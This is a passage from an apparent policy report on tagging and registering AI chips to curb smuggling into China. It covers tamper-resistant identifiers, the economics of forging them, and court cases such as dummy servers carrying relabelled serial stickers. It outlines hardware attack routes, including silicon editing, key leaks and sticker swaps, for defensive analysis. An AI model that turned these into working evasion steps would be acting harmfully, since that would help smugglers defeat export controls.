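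That result is a serious problem for using today's attestation against smugglers, but it doesn't mean that anybody has read a private key out of a GPU. The weakness was in the server's main processor, which Nvidia's confidential computing relies on.

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* defends trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that confidential computing uses, and attributes such failures to weak demand for security. Intel once had stronger memory protection but dropped it because it slowed the processor down. The essay argues that most customers won't give up more than a few percent of performance for security. If that is right, chipmakers could make their chips much more secure once a government or a large customer insisted, though this wouldn't help with the chips they have already sold.

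Few published studies test AI chips against an owner who wants to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues note that most physical security research covers smart cards and other small, low-power devices, and that engineers haven't extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips, which would be a cheap way to learn more.

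### Altering the silicon

A blown fuse is a broken metal link that electric current cannot repair. An attacker would have to take off the chip's package and rebuild the link with a focused ion beam, an instrument that can remove and deposit material on the scale of a chip's wiring. Semiconductor companies use these machines to investigate manufacturing faults, so many places have the equipment and people who can operate it. The operator would also have to find the few connections they need among tens of billions of transistors, usually without the designer's drawings.

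O'Gara and colleagues report that ion beams and electron microscopes are getting cheaper and more accessible. But newer chips have smaller features under more layers of metal, which makes a particular circuit harder to find and reach. This complexity also makes it harder for defenders to find a malicious circuit hidden in the design.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip, beside circuits that it can't run without. An attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip, any of which might ruin it. The blocks are meant to stop an unlicensed chip from working, but a designer could protect the circuits that handle a device key in a similar way. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives figures of about 40,000 transistors per block and 10,000 blocks per chip, for a total of 400 million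 transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to resist attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

Opening a package and closing it again also leaves traces. The blogger nacicankaya lists what a laboratory can look for: damaged surfaces, materials that don't match the manufacturer's, and poor bonds between the die and its package. Some surface tests detect contamination at a few parts per billion, so they should in principle pick up chemical residue even after cleaning. nacicankaya looked for published work that used such tests to detect tampering and found none. Somebody has to send the chip to a laboratory, so these tests are better suited to a few suspicious chips than to routine inspection.

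### Enclosures that detect tampering

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several terms that people often confuse. A *tamper-proof* device would defeat every relevant attacker. A *tamper-resistant* device makes attacks too expensive for some attackers. A *tamper-evident* device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it. A *tamper-respondent* device reacts to interference, such as by erasing its keys.

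Tamper evidence is the easiest of these to add. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. People have learned to defeat some older seals, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do so unnoticed across a large share of a data centre. Inspectors can look for tampering by examining a random sample of chips. If an owner has tampered with 5% of the chips in a large facility and inspectors examine 60, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise an altered chip only half the time, the chance of catching the owner is still about 78%.

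The chips themselves currently provide little evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that commercial GPUs, including the H100, have no sealed log of their past use.

A tamper-responding enclosure goes further by including a small circuit that erases the keys or destroys the chip when a sensor reading goes out of range. A typical design wraps the protected electronics in a fine mesh of conducting wire, and the circuit inside keeps measuring the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks the mesh. Some designs send radio waves around the inside of the box and detect changes in the echo, and extra sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation. A battery keeps the circuit working while the machine is unplugged or in transit.

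Engineers can avoid the battery by using the enclosure as a PUF. The device calculates its key from a fingerprint of tiny irregularities in the mesh, so a hole in the wall changes the fingerprint and the key is lost. An ordinary SRAM PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip in this way. Petrie and Aarne caution that calculating the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that derives the key from the enclosure at startup, then uses the same sensors as a tamper alarm while the device is running.

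If the enclosure erases the key when it detects tampering, nobody can copy the chip's identity. But if the chip can still run AI models, erasing the key also rids the smuggler of the tag. So either the chip has to stop working permanently, or an official has to follow up when it stops reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could send a regular "all OK" signal and that officials could investigate any chip that misses one.

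Permanent shutdown makes false alarms expensive because each one means losing a working chip. Even if each enclosure averaged only one false alarm per century, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would lose about two chips a week.

Heat is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, at up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater. The enclosure has to let air or liquid through to carry this heat away, without leaving an opening for tools.

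Enclosures also make repairs harder. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Nvidia sells racks of 72 GPUs. At that rate, a sealed rack would have about a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement each year, if failures are independent. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design than small ones, but builders who choose them would have to include spare chips or accept that the enclosures will regularly need to be opened.

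### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The best-known test of such protections is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and encrypt data. Accredited laboratories check a module against the requirements for one of four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings. At Level 3, the module must also erase its unprotected keys when somebody opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction, along with defences against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

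In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating, Level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these, although researchers did break an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the enclosures work, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they would withstand attack by a government laboratory.

A certificate also covers only the module that the laboratory tested. If Nvidia put a Level 4 key store on a board, the certificate would not cover the connection between the key store and the GPU, so a smuggler might attack that connection instead. O'Gara and colleagues call for a version of the standard written for AI hardware, with added requirements for high-performance chips and for leaks through side channels such as power use. A certificate also shows a buyer only that a module met the requirements for its level, not whether defeating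 it would cost $1,000 or $10 million.

### The cost of forging

Forging identifiers pays when the average cost per chip is less than the extra profit forging brings on each smuggled chip. If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* to apply to each of *N* chips, the average cost is *F*/*N* + *c* per chip. If *F* is $5 million and *N* is 10,000, development adds only $500 a chip.

The table compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is expensive to develop but costs only $20 a chip to repeat, because it exploits a flaw shared by every chip of the same model. The second requires $15,000 of laboratory work on each chip.

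| Chips forged | Shared flaw: *F* = $5 million, *c* = $20 | Work on each chip: *F* = $1 million, *c* = $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,020 per chip | $25,000 per chip |
| 1,000 | $5,020 per chip | $16,000 per chip |
| 10,000 | $520 per chip | $15,100 per chip |
| 100,000 | $70 per chip | $15,010 per chip |

Suppose a successful forgery adds $5,000 to a smuggler's profit on a chip. The laboratory attack would never be profitable, however many chips the smuggler handles, but exploiting the shared flaw would become profitable at about 1,000 chips. Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling into China was the equivalent of 290,000 H100s. Spread across that many chips, a $5 million attack would cost $17 per chip.

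This is why a flaw shared by every chip of the same model is worse than a costly attack on one chip. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) likewise wants the attacker's total cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of devices. As an example of what might achieve this, Rohlf gives a PUF whose key must be extracted from each device. A software flaw common to all the devices would take little effort to exploit once somebody had found it.

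So defenders gain more from raising *c* than from raising *F*. They can also keep *N* small. If Nvidia closed the flaw after smugglers had used it on 500 chips, each forgery would have cost $10,020, and the smugglers would have lost money. O'Gara and colleagues recommend varying the design from chip to chip where possible, so that an attack on one version works on only a fraction of the chips. Frequent new generations also help if each one fixes the previous one's flaws.

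The risk of getting caught adds to the smuggler's cost. If an inspection has a 15% chance of exposing each forgery, and the smuggler loses a $30,000 chip when it does, the expected loss is $4,500 per chip. Adding the $520 per chip for a shared flaw used on 10,000 chips brings the cost to $5,020, just above the profit. At a 10% chance of exposure, the total is $3,520, and forgery is profitable again.

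The extra profit also varies. A forged identifier adds profit only when it passes a check that would otherwise have stopped the sale, so if nobody checks, the smuggler has no reason to make one.

### Leaks at the factory and in firmware

An attacker doesn't need an ion beam if they can get the keys from the place where workers install them. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip between manufacture and delivery, during steps such as packaging and testing. One dishonest employee with a copy of the key list could give smugglers thousands of identities at almost no cost per chip.

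Even well-guarded chip companies have trouble with insiders. nacicankaya recounts that in August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from company screens. A list of device keys would be no harder to photograph, though this case didn't involve any.

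The obvious remedy is for each chip to generate its private key internally, so that no such list exists. A dishonest supplier could still build in a back door. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on the chip itself, and warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Ansari considers back doors the more serious threat from a government. A back door added during design, manufacture or packaging affects the whole production run, while editing chips one at a time doesn't scale.

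Recovering from a key leak would hurt honest owners. If 50,000 keys leaked and smugglers used 2,000 of them, the manufacturer could cancel all 50,000 certificates. But owners of the 48,000 lawfully held chips could then no longer prove the chips' identity, and someone would have to visit the chips to enrol them again.

Manufacturers can repair some flaws with a firmware update. Chips with secure boot run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical attacks can bypass secure boot on chips without the right protections. An update also can't change a circuit or make a stolen key secret again. Rohlf compares patching these devices with patching ordinary software, and points out that the owner of a smuggled chip may refuse to install an update. The registry gives officials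 some leverage, because they can reject attestation reports that show outdated firmware and ask the registered holder why they haven't updated it.

The key that signs the firmware then needs better protection than any device key, because someone who stole it could write an update that made every chip of that model report whatever the thief wanted.

### How long better chips would take

A manufacturer can send a firmware update to existing chips, but the update depends on whatever physical protection those chips already have. Retrofitting means adding a part to finished hardware, such as a seal, an enclosure, or a replacement network card that contains a security processor. This can strengthen chips already in use, but an added part is easier to separate from the chip than a circuit on the die. Petrie and Aarne think that, if the work went smoothly, firmware or retrofitted parts for their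 proposal, which is far more ambitious than an identifier, could be ready in two to four years.

Building the protection into the chip takes longer. CNAS estimated that leading companies could harden their chips in 18 months at best and four years at worst. The new chips then have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become useless for frontier AI, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the transition would end between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034.

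Even that estimate may be optimistic for smuggling. It assumes that the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its recent pace, because rapid growth makes old chips unimportant. It also concerns when leading developers will have moved on, but a Chinese company that can't buy the newest chips has good reason to keep using older ones. Meanwhile, as O'Gara and colleagues note, manufacturers keep making chips without the stronger protection. A registry that started now would have to rely on the device keys and serial numbers that chips already carry.

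### Smugglers and governments

Supporters of tagging don't claim that chips can be unbeatable. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined cheat can get past it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US chip registry, expected security features on chips to be hard to build and probably possible to bypass. It still predicted that a registry enforced worldwide would quickly reduce smuggling by making it much clearer who holds the chips.

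Ansari divides attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid rules or fees will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and chipmakers already know how to address many of these. Well-funded groups outside government can physically attack selected chips. Governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart and study it completely. Ansari would therefore aim to make cheating cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and to ensure that tampering by governments leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

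Rohlf doubts that this is enough. A government that can get hold of many devices can usually overcome the difficulties of a physical attack, and it would spend far more on defeating export controls than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones. Rohlf expects such an attacker to find and exploit any flaw, so the protection would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. Petrie and Aarne, who favour secure enclosures, also concede that governments can probably defeat the best ones available, though they can't say what that would cost per device.

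Most of the disagreement is about that unknown cost. If a government has to spend $15,000 of laboratory time on every chip, a tag still makes smuggling slower and more expensive. If it finds a shared flaw, it can pay the $5 million itself and give the method to smugglers, who then pay only the $20. The 2025 break of attestation makes the second case hard to dismiss, at least for current hardware. A government also doesn't need to make a profit, so it may keep paying after a commercial smuggler would stop.

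Even so, a laboratory in China can't hide the smuggling by itself. Once chip 4471 has left Malaysia, the company registered as its holder needs something in the rack that can pass for it. A cheap computer with the extracted key would pass a remote check of the signature, but it would fail if an inspector unplugged the network cables and gave it a task that only an H100 could finish in an hour. To pass that test, the company would have to keep another H100 in the rack, so it would gain nothing by smuggling out the first.

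## Smuggling cases: what serial numbers revealed and what they missed

The hardest of these attacks require a laboratory or a stolen key. The known cases suggest that smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China without either, because the people checking mostly read labels and paperwork.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Many of these chips were newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equaled that of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total.

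Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had gone missing or gone to China, about 157,000 in all. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000 of them. It then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

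The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to detect. Suppose 100,000 chips remain after the reductions. The true total is 125,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 400,000 if they detect 25%, and a million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI treats this whole range as plausible and uses a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smugglers are easier to catch than tax evaders.

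The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it used ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor, which give a total between about 7,800 and 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI also allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was equivalent to 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

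In a CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median was 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used news reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Vendors can advertise chips they don't have, or the same chips as another vendor. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is close to theirs, but it took its vendor figures largely from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

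Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was slow to accept that chips were being smuggled. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, recalls that Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In March 2026, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials and influenced their decision to license sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). When he conceded to the Senate on 3 December that smuggling was going on, Huang described "sources of leakages" along the supply chain.

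In his written statement that day, Huang said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. That could be true even if smuggling is extensive, because Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final buyer. The machines' weight does little to prevent smuggling, since smugglers can hire freight companies.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far involves servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. The main public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant, and the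 department does not name it.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. The company ordered servers at their direction, as if for its own use, and its executives helped them prepare false documents to satisfy the manufacturer's compliance staff. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. The manufacturer sent them through Taiwan to the front company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China.

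The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, or around 16,000 chips at the same average price. They have not put an exact figure on the rest, but the indictment alleges that the front company had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Anyone who compared its orders with the size of its data centres could have noticed the mismatch without checking serial numbers.

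To hide the servers' absence, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas. Some stood in for the real ones when the manufacturer audited them in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the dummies, and then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

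The only identifier was therefore a number printed on a box or a server's casing. An inspector could have compared every sticker with the sales records and found that they all matched. An electronic check of the chips would have exposed the fraud immediately, because a dummy has no working chip to respond. Switching on a dummy would have exposed it too, so the case supports turning on the machines more than it supports any particular design of tag.

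If inspectors began switching servers on, smugglers might fill the warehouse with cheap working machines that report the expected serial numbers. A device key would then matter more, because those machines would fail attestation.

Inspectors may not be able to test servers in a warehouse, because the chips in an eight-chip B200 server can draw 9.6 kilowatts at full load and the building may not have a suitable power supply. They could instead choose a few servers at random and test them elsewhere. If half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, testing five would give a 97% chance of finding at least one.

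The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves, preferably with little warning. A December 2024 investigation by The Information, cited in Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee, found that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. Sellers and officials had public warning of this trick a year before the Commerce Department's inspection.

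Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege in the indictment that he helped to stage the dummies in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. His plea admits the offences, but not necessarily every detail that prosecutors have described, and it does not establish anybody else's guilt.

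The charges against Liaw and Chang are unproven, and both are presumed innocent. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Liaw's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Sun's plea. Super Micro has ended its relationship with all three men.

### Missing chips at Megaspeed

Investigators can also find a discrepancy by counting. Epoch AI quotes press reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that refused to let Nvidia inspect some boxed servers, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers and racks, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for.

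The missing chips may not all have gone to China. Some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. Counting servers shows how many chips are missing, but not which ones. To identify them, Nvidia would need to compare the serial numbers it found with those of the chips it had sold. Anyone who later found one of the missing chips could then trace it back to Megaspeed.

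Reading identifiers from the silicon would make an inventory harder to fake, though it would not locate missing chips. This could soon matter, because Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If the auditors only read labels, the same kind of dummies as in the Super Micro case could fool them. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent its imported hardware on to other countries. Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

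### A serial number that led back to a sale

In November 2026, ordinary serial numbers helped trace Nvidia chips reportedly in China, as supporters of tagging hope identifiers will. Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to the businesswoman who used to control Megaspeed. Its reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, used its records to trace the numbers to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

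The identifier in this case was on the server, and nobody outside China had to touch the machine. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) gives a possible reason the documents included serial numbers. Reuters had found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to the same businesswoman had used up to $270 million in AI equipment to secure financing. Much of the equipment was registered at the same Shanghai site. A lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay, so borrowers have good reason to give the real serial numbers, though smugglers who don't need a loan do not.

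The trace came about a year too late to stop the shipment, and it went only one step back. Gigabyte said it did not know how the system had reached China. It had relied on customers' written promises not to divert servers or rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. Gigabyte also believed it had made smaller shipments to the same customer afterwards, which an earlier trace might have prevented.

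Checking the chips themselves would have added little to this trace, because the documents were enough to identify the sale. Someone can move chips out of a server without changing the server's serial number, so a check could have confirmed that these chips were still in the system Gigabyte built. But the data centre's operator would have had to cooperate.

### Orders and shipments stopped by ordinary checks

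In several other cases, officials or sellers stopped the goods but have not disclosed using any identifier to do so. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, also from March 2026, describes the clearest of these cases. Prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English tried to buy servers from a Californian company in the name of Thai businesses and send them to China.

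In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and signed a certificate that they were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million in January 2024. The seller became suspicious when English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip's manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user. The sale fell through, as did a second order for 500 servers.

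Ordinary customer checks were enough to keep the servers from leaving the seller, so no identifier could have helped. This supports the suggestion by Sastry and colleagues that such checks might cost less than tagging, at least against smugglers as careless as these. In a text message that prosecutors published, Zheng warned Kelly not to mention China, then added that "no one can hold it as evidence" against them. The Super Micro defendants, by contrast, allegedly included people inside the seller, who would have known much better what its compliance staff wanted to see.

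Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports on Taiwanese indictments over servers with some of Nvidia's newest chips. The authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 servers in one shipment from Taiwan, again because of problems with the documents, but eight got through. In all, 74 servers reached China, so the authorities caught about 43% of the 130. With better documents, those 56 might have got through too. A tag would have made a difference only if somebody at the port had read it and checked it against a list of servers that were not supposed to leave.

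Malaysian customs officers found another 30 servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 15 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the servers were on their way from one Asian country to another, and that officials suspected a smuggling syndicate. Officials have not announced any check of serial numbers or chips. They already had the servers, so they did not need to read the silicon to stop the shipment, but doing so could help trace the chips to their first buyer, even if somebody had changed the labels.

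Much less is public about a case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025. Quartz (2026) describes it as the alleged export of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and doesn't mention any identifier. According to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*, the department announced the case on the same day that President Trump announced plans to allow H200 sales to China. Once such sales are lawful, finding an H200 in China no longer proves that somebody smuggled it.

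### Chips moved to new boards

Repair shops are the best argument for putting the identifier in the silicon. Reporters from the computer hardware site Gamers Nexus travelled through Hong Kong, Taiwan and several cities in mainland China for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). They found independent shops that take working chips from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and rebuild the GPUs, sometimes with more memory than Nvidia's own products have. One man they met considered it no big deal to desolder a GPU and replace its solder balls.

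To move a chip to another board, a technician heats the original board until the solder melts, lifts off the package that holds the die, and cleans it. The technician then puts a new grid of tiny solder balls on the underside of the package, sets it on the other board, and heats it again. The chip now works on a board that has a different serial number or none.

Suppose a registry lists a GPU by its board's number, 8802. The board fails, and a shop moves the chip to board 3157. Anyone who looks up 3157 will find a different chip's history or none at all. The registered holder can still show an inspector board 8802, with a genuine Nvidia label and the right number, although its chip is gone. Gamers Nexus does not report anyone deceiving inspectors this way, and the shops were mostly doing repairs. But a real board with the right sticker would be more convincing to an inspector than a replica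 of a whole server.

The fused chip ID and the device key would both move with the chip. Attestation on the new board would identify it as the chip that used to be on 8802, and an inspector who queried the old board would get no response. These checks work only if someone can reach the chip and has a reason to run them. The repairer and the new owner have no such reason, and reselling the chip is legal in China.

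Gamers Nexus also reports that one of its viewers met a smuggler in the western United States who had a GPU testing rig in his Toyota Prius, evidently to check that hardware worked before he paid for it. This check was more demanding than the ones the dummy servers were built to pass.

| Case | Identifier checked, and its level | Would a check of the silicon have exposed the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
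| Super Micro dummies | Printed serial numbers on boxes and server casings | Yes, as would switching a server on |
| Megaspeed | An inventory of servers and racks | It would not have located missing chips, but could have ruled out dummies |
| Gigabyte system in Shanghai | Server serial numbers in Chinese documents | Not needed to trace the sale |
| H100s and H200s worth $160 million | None reported | Only if someone had read the chips in transit or in China |
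| Thai orders | None, as no servers shipped | No |
| Servers sent through Japan | None reported; officials stopped them over documents | Only if the port had a list to compare them with |
| Kuala Lumpur seizure | None reported | Not needed to stop them, but could help to trace the buyer |
| Chips on new boards | None reported | Yes, if an inspector could reach the chip |

### Schemes that nobody has detected

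Known cases are a poor sample of smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which is only a minimum for the total. BIS finds cases through trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Smugglers who leave few traces in these sources are less likely to be indicted. Those who are indicted may have run unusually large operations, been unusually careless, or worked with someone who talked.

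Officials also have limited means to look for smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and noted that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly restrict investigations inside China. Smugglers told journalists that they sometimes label their shipments as tea or toys, so customs officers have little reason to open them.

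Investigators had more success with Western chips that reached Russia, because Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian military equipment and researchers could examine the chips inside. Nobody is collecting AI servers from Chinese data centres this way. The Gigabyte case depended on documents, and smugglers who read about it now know not to put real serial numbers in their paperwork.

The cases also can't show how many people a better identifier would deter. People who consider smuggling and give up leave no record. And if a smuggler who would have failed a silicon check in 2025 had expected one, he might have kept enough genuine chips in the warehouse to satisfy a small sample, or refused the inspection and accepted the loss of future orders.

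None of these cases involves a forged device key or an altered fuse, but that doesn't show that those protections are too strong for smugglers. The inspectors in the Super Micro case were checking stickers, so a hair dryer was enough to defeat the inspection.

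## Registries: recording every transfer and auditing the record

Gigabyte could trace the Shanghai system to a customer in Malaysia but no further, because it had no record of what happened after that sale. A registry would record every later owner. Owners may lie or forget to report, so several designs add audits, in which officials pick chips at random from the registry and ask the owners to show them.

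### One chip's record

The record of chip 4471 would begin at the factory, when workers burn its ID into the silicon. After certifying the chip's device key, Nvidia would add the public key, the chip's model, and its own name as the first holder. A record started this early would also cover dies diverted before assembly, like those TSMC made for Sophgo.

Nvidia then sells the chip to a server maker and reports the sale. The registry shows the server maker as the new holder only after the server maker confirms it. If the seller's word were enough, a smuggler could explain away a missing chip by claiming to have sold it to a company that never bought it. The buyer's confirmation is also easier to test, because a buyer who has the chip can get it to sign a challenge, while a seller cannot prove that he no longer has it.

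A reseller can't switch on every chip in servers that are still boxed, so the registry could let resellers sign for sealed boxes and require proof from the chips when a cloud company installs the machines. If a box turns out to contain dummies, officials would at least know which companies had signed for it. nacicankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip on, which would make it hard for a company to deny later that it had handled the chip.

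Suppose the chip reaches the Malaysian cloud company, which rents it to a customer for six months. The chip keeps the same owner and stays in the same rack, so the registry needs a separate entry for the renter. Many cloud companies rent by the hour, and one chip might have dozens of renters in a week. A registry could require entries only for customers who rent a lot of computing power at once.

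Reports of lost or scrapped chips deserve more suspicion, because an owner can use them to close a record without naming a buyer. The cloud company might report that it had scrapped chip 4471 after a board failure, when a repair shop in Shenzhen had already moved the chip to a new board. To check such a report, an official could read the chip's ID and then watch somebody crush it, though a chip that has really failed may be unable to report its ID. This check is too much trouble for one chip but would be worth doing if a company said it had scrapped 500.

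### Who reports, and to whom

A registry's purpose determines which chips it has to cover. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on training large AI models. Chips would save occasional snapshots of their work, and developers would have to show that the snapshots came from permitted training. A developer could get around this by leaving some chips out, so the paper also calls for a directory of chip owners. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a worldwide registry in a plan for halting the training of dangerously powerful models. For either purpose, the registry has to include chips that never leave the United States.

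A registry for export controls can be smaller. In 2023 CNAS proposed that BIS record exported chips and inspect a sample of them. Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (April 2024) proposes starting with the manufacturers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would need to deal with only two or three American companies at that stage. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist came closest to an actual rule by drafting text for a notification requirement.

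| Design | Who reports | Who holds the data | How it would reach foreign resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | Exporters, then owners who resell, lose or destroy chips | BIS | Inspections, investigations and temporary bans on buying more |
| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | Manufacturers, then companies that transfer chips | BIS | A wider claim of US legal authority, backed by the threat of losing supplies |
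| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | The owner before each transfer | BIS | Penalties under existing export rules, and pressure through Nvidia |

Under the draft by Grunewald and Fist, reports would include each item's serial number, defined as "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device". This definition is sensible because a seller couldn't report the number on a sticker if an inspector could read a more tamper-resistant identifier. But only the previous owner would have to report, so the buyer wouldn't have to confirm anything.

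Reports would also arrive late. An owner who transferred chips on 1 July would have until 31 August to report it. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went to China starting in late April 2025, and the first reports would not have been due until the end of May.

The draft covers only changes of owner or location that involve a foreign place or company. If one American company sold chips to another inside the United States, nobody would have to report the sale. If the buyer then smuggled the chips abroad, the first required report would have to come from the buyer.

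#### Reaching resellers abroad

The United States applies its export rules to some goods even after they leave the country. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it also claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring reports of sales between foreign companies, and thought that requiring them worldwide would take a "drastic expansion" of the rule. The group also expected allies to object to the extra American surveillance.

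Grunewald and Fist think BIS could act under its existing powers, and they modelled their draft on a reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras. A reseller in Singapore that failed to report would break US export rules. BIS could fine it, add it to the Entity List of organisations subject to special export restrictions, and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it.

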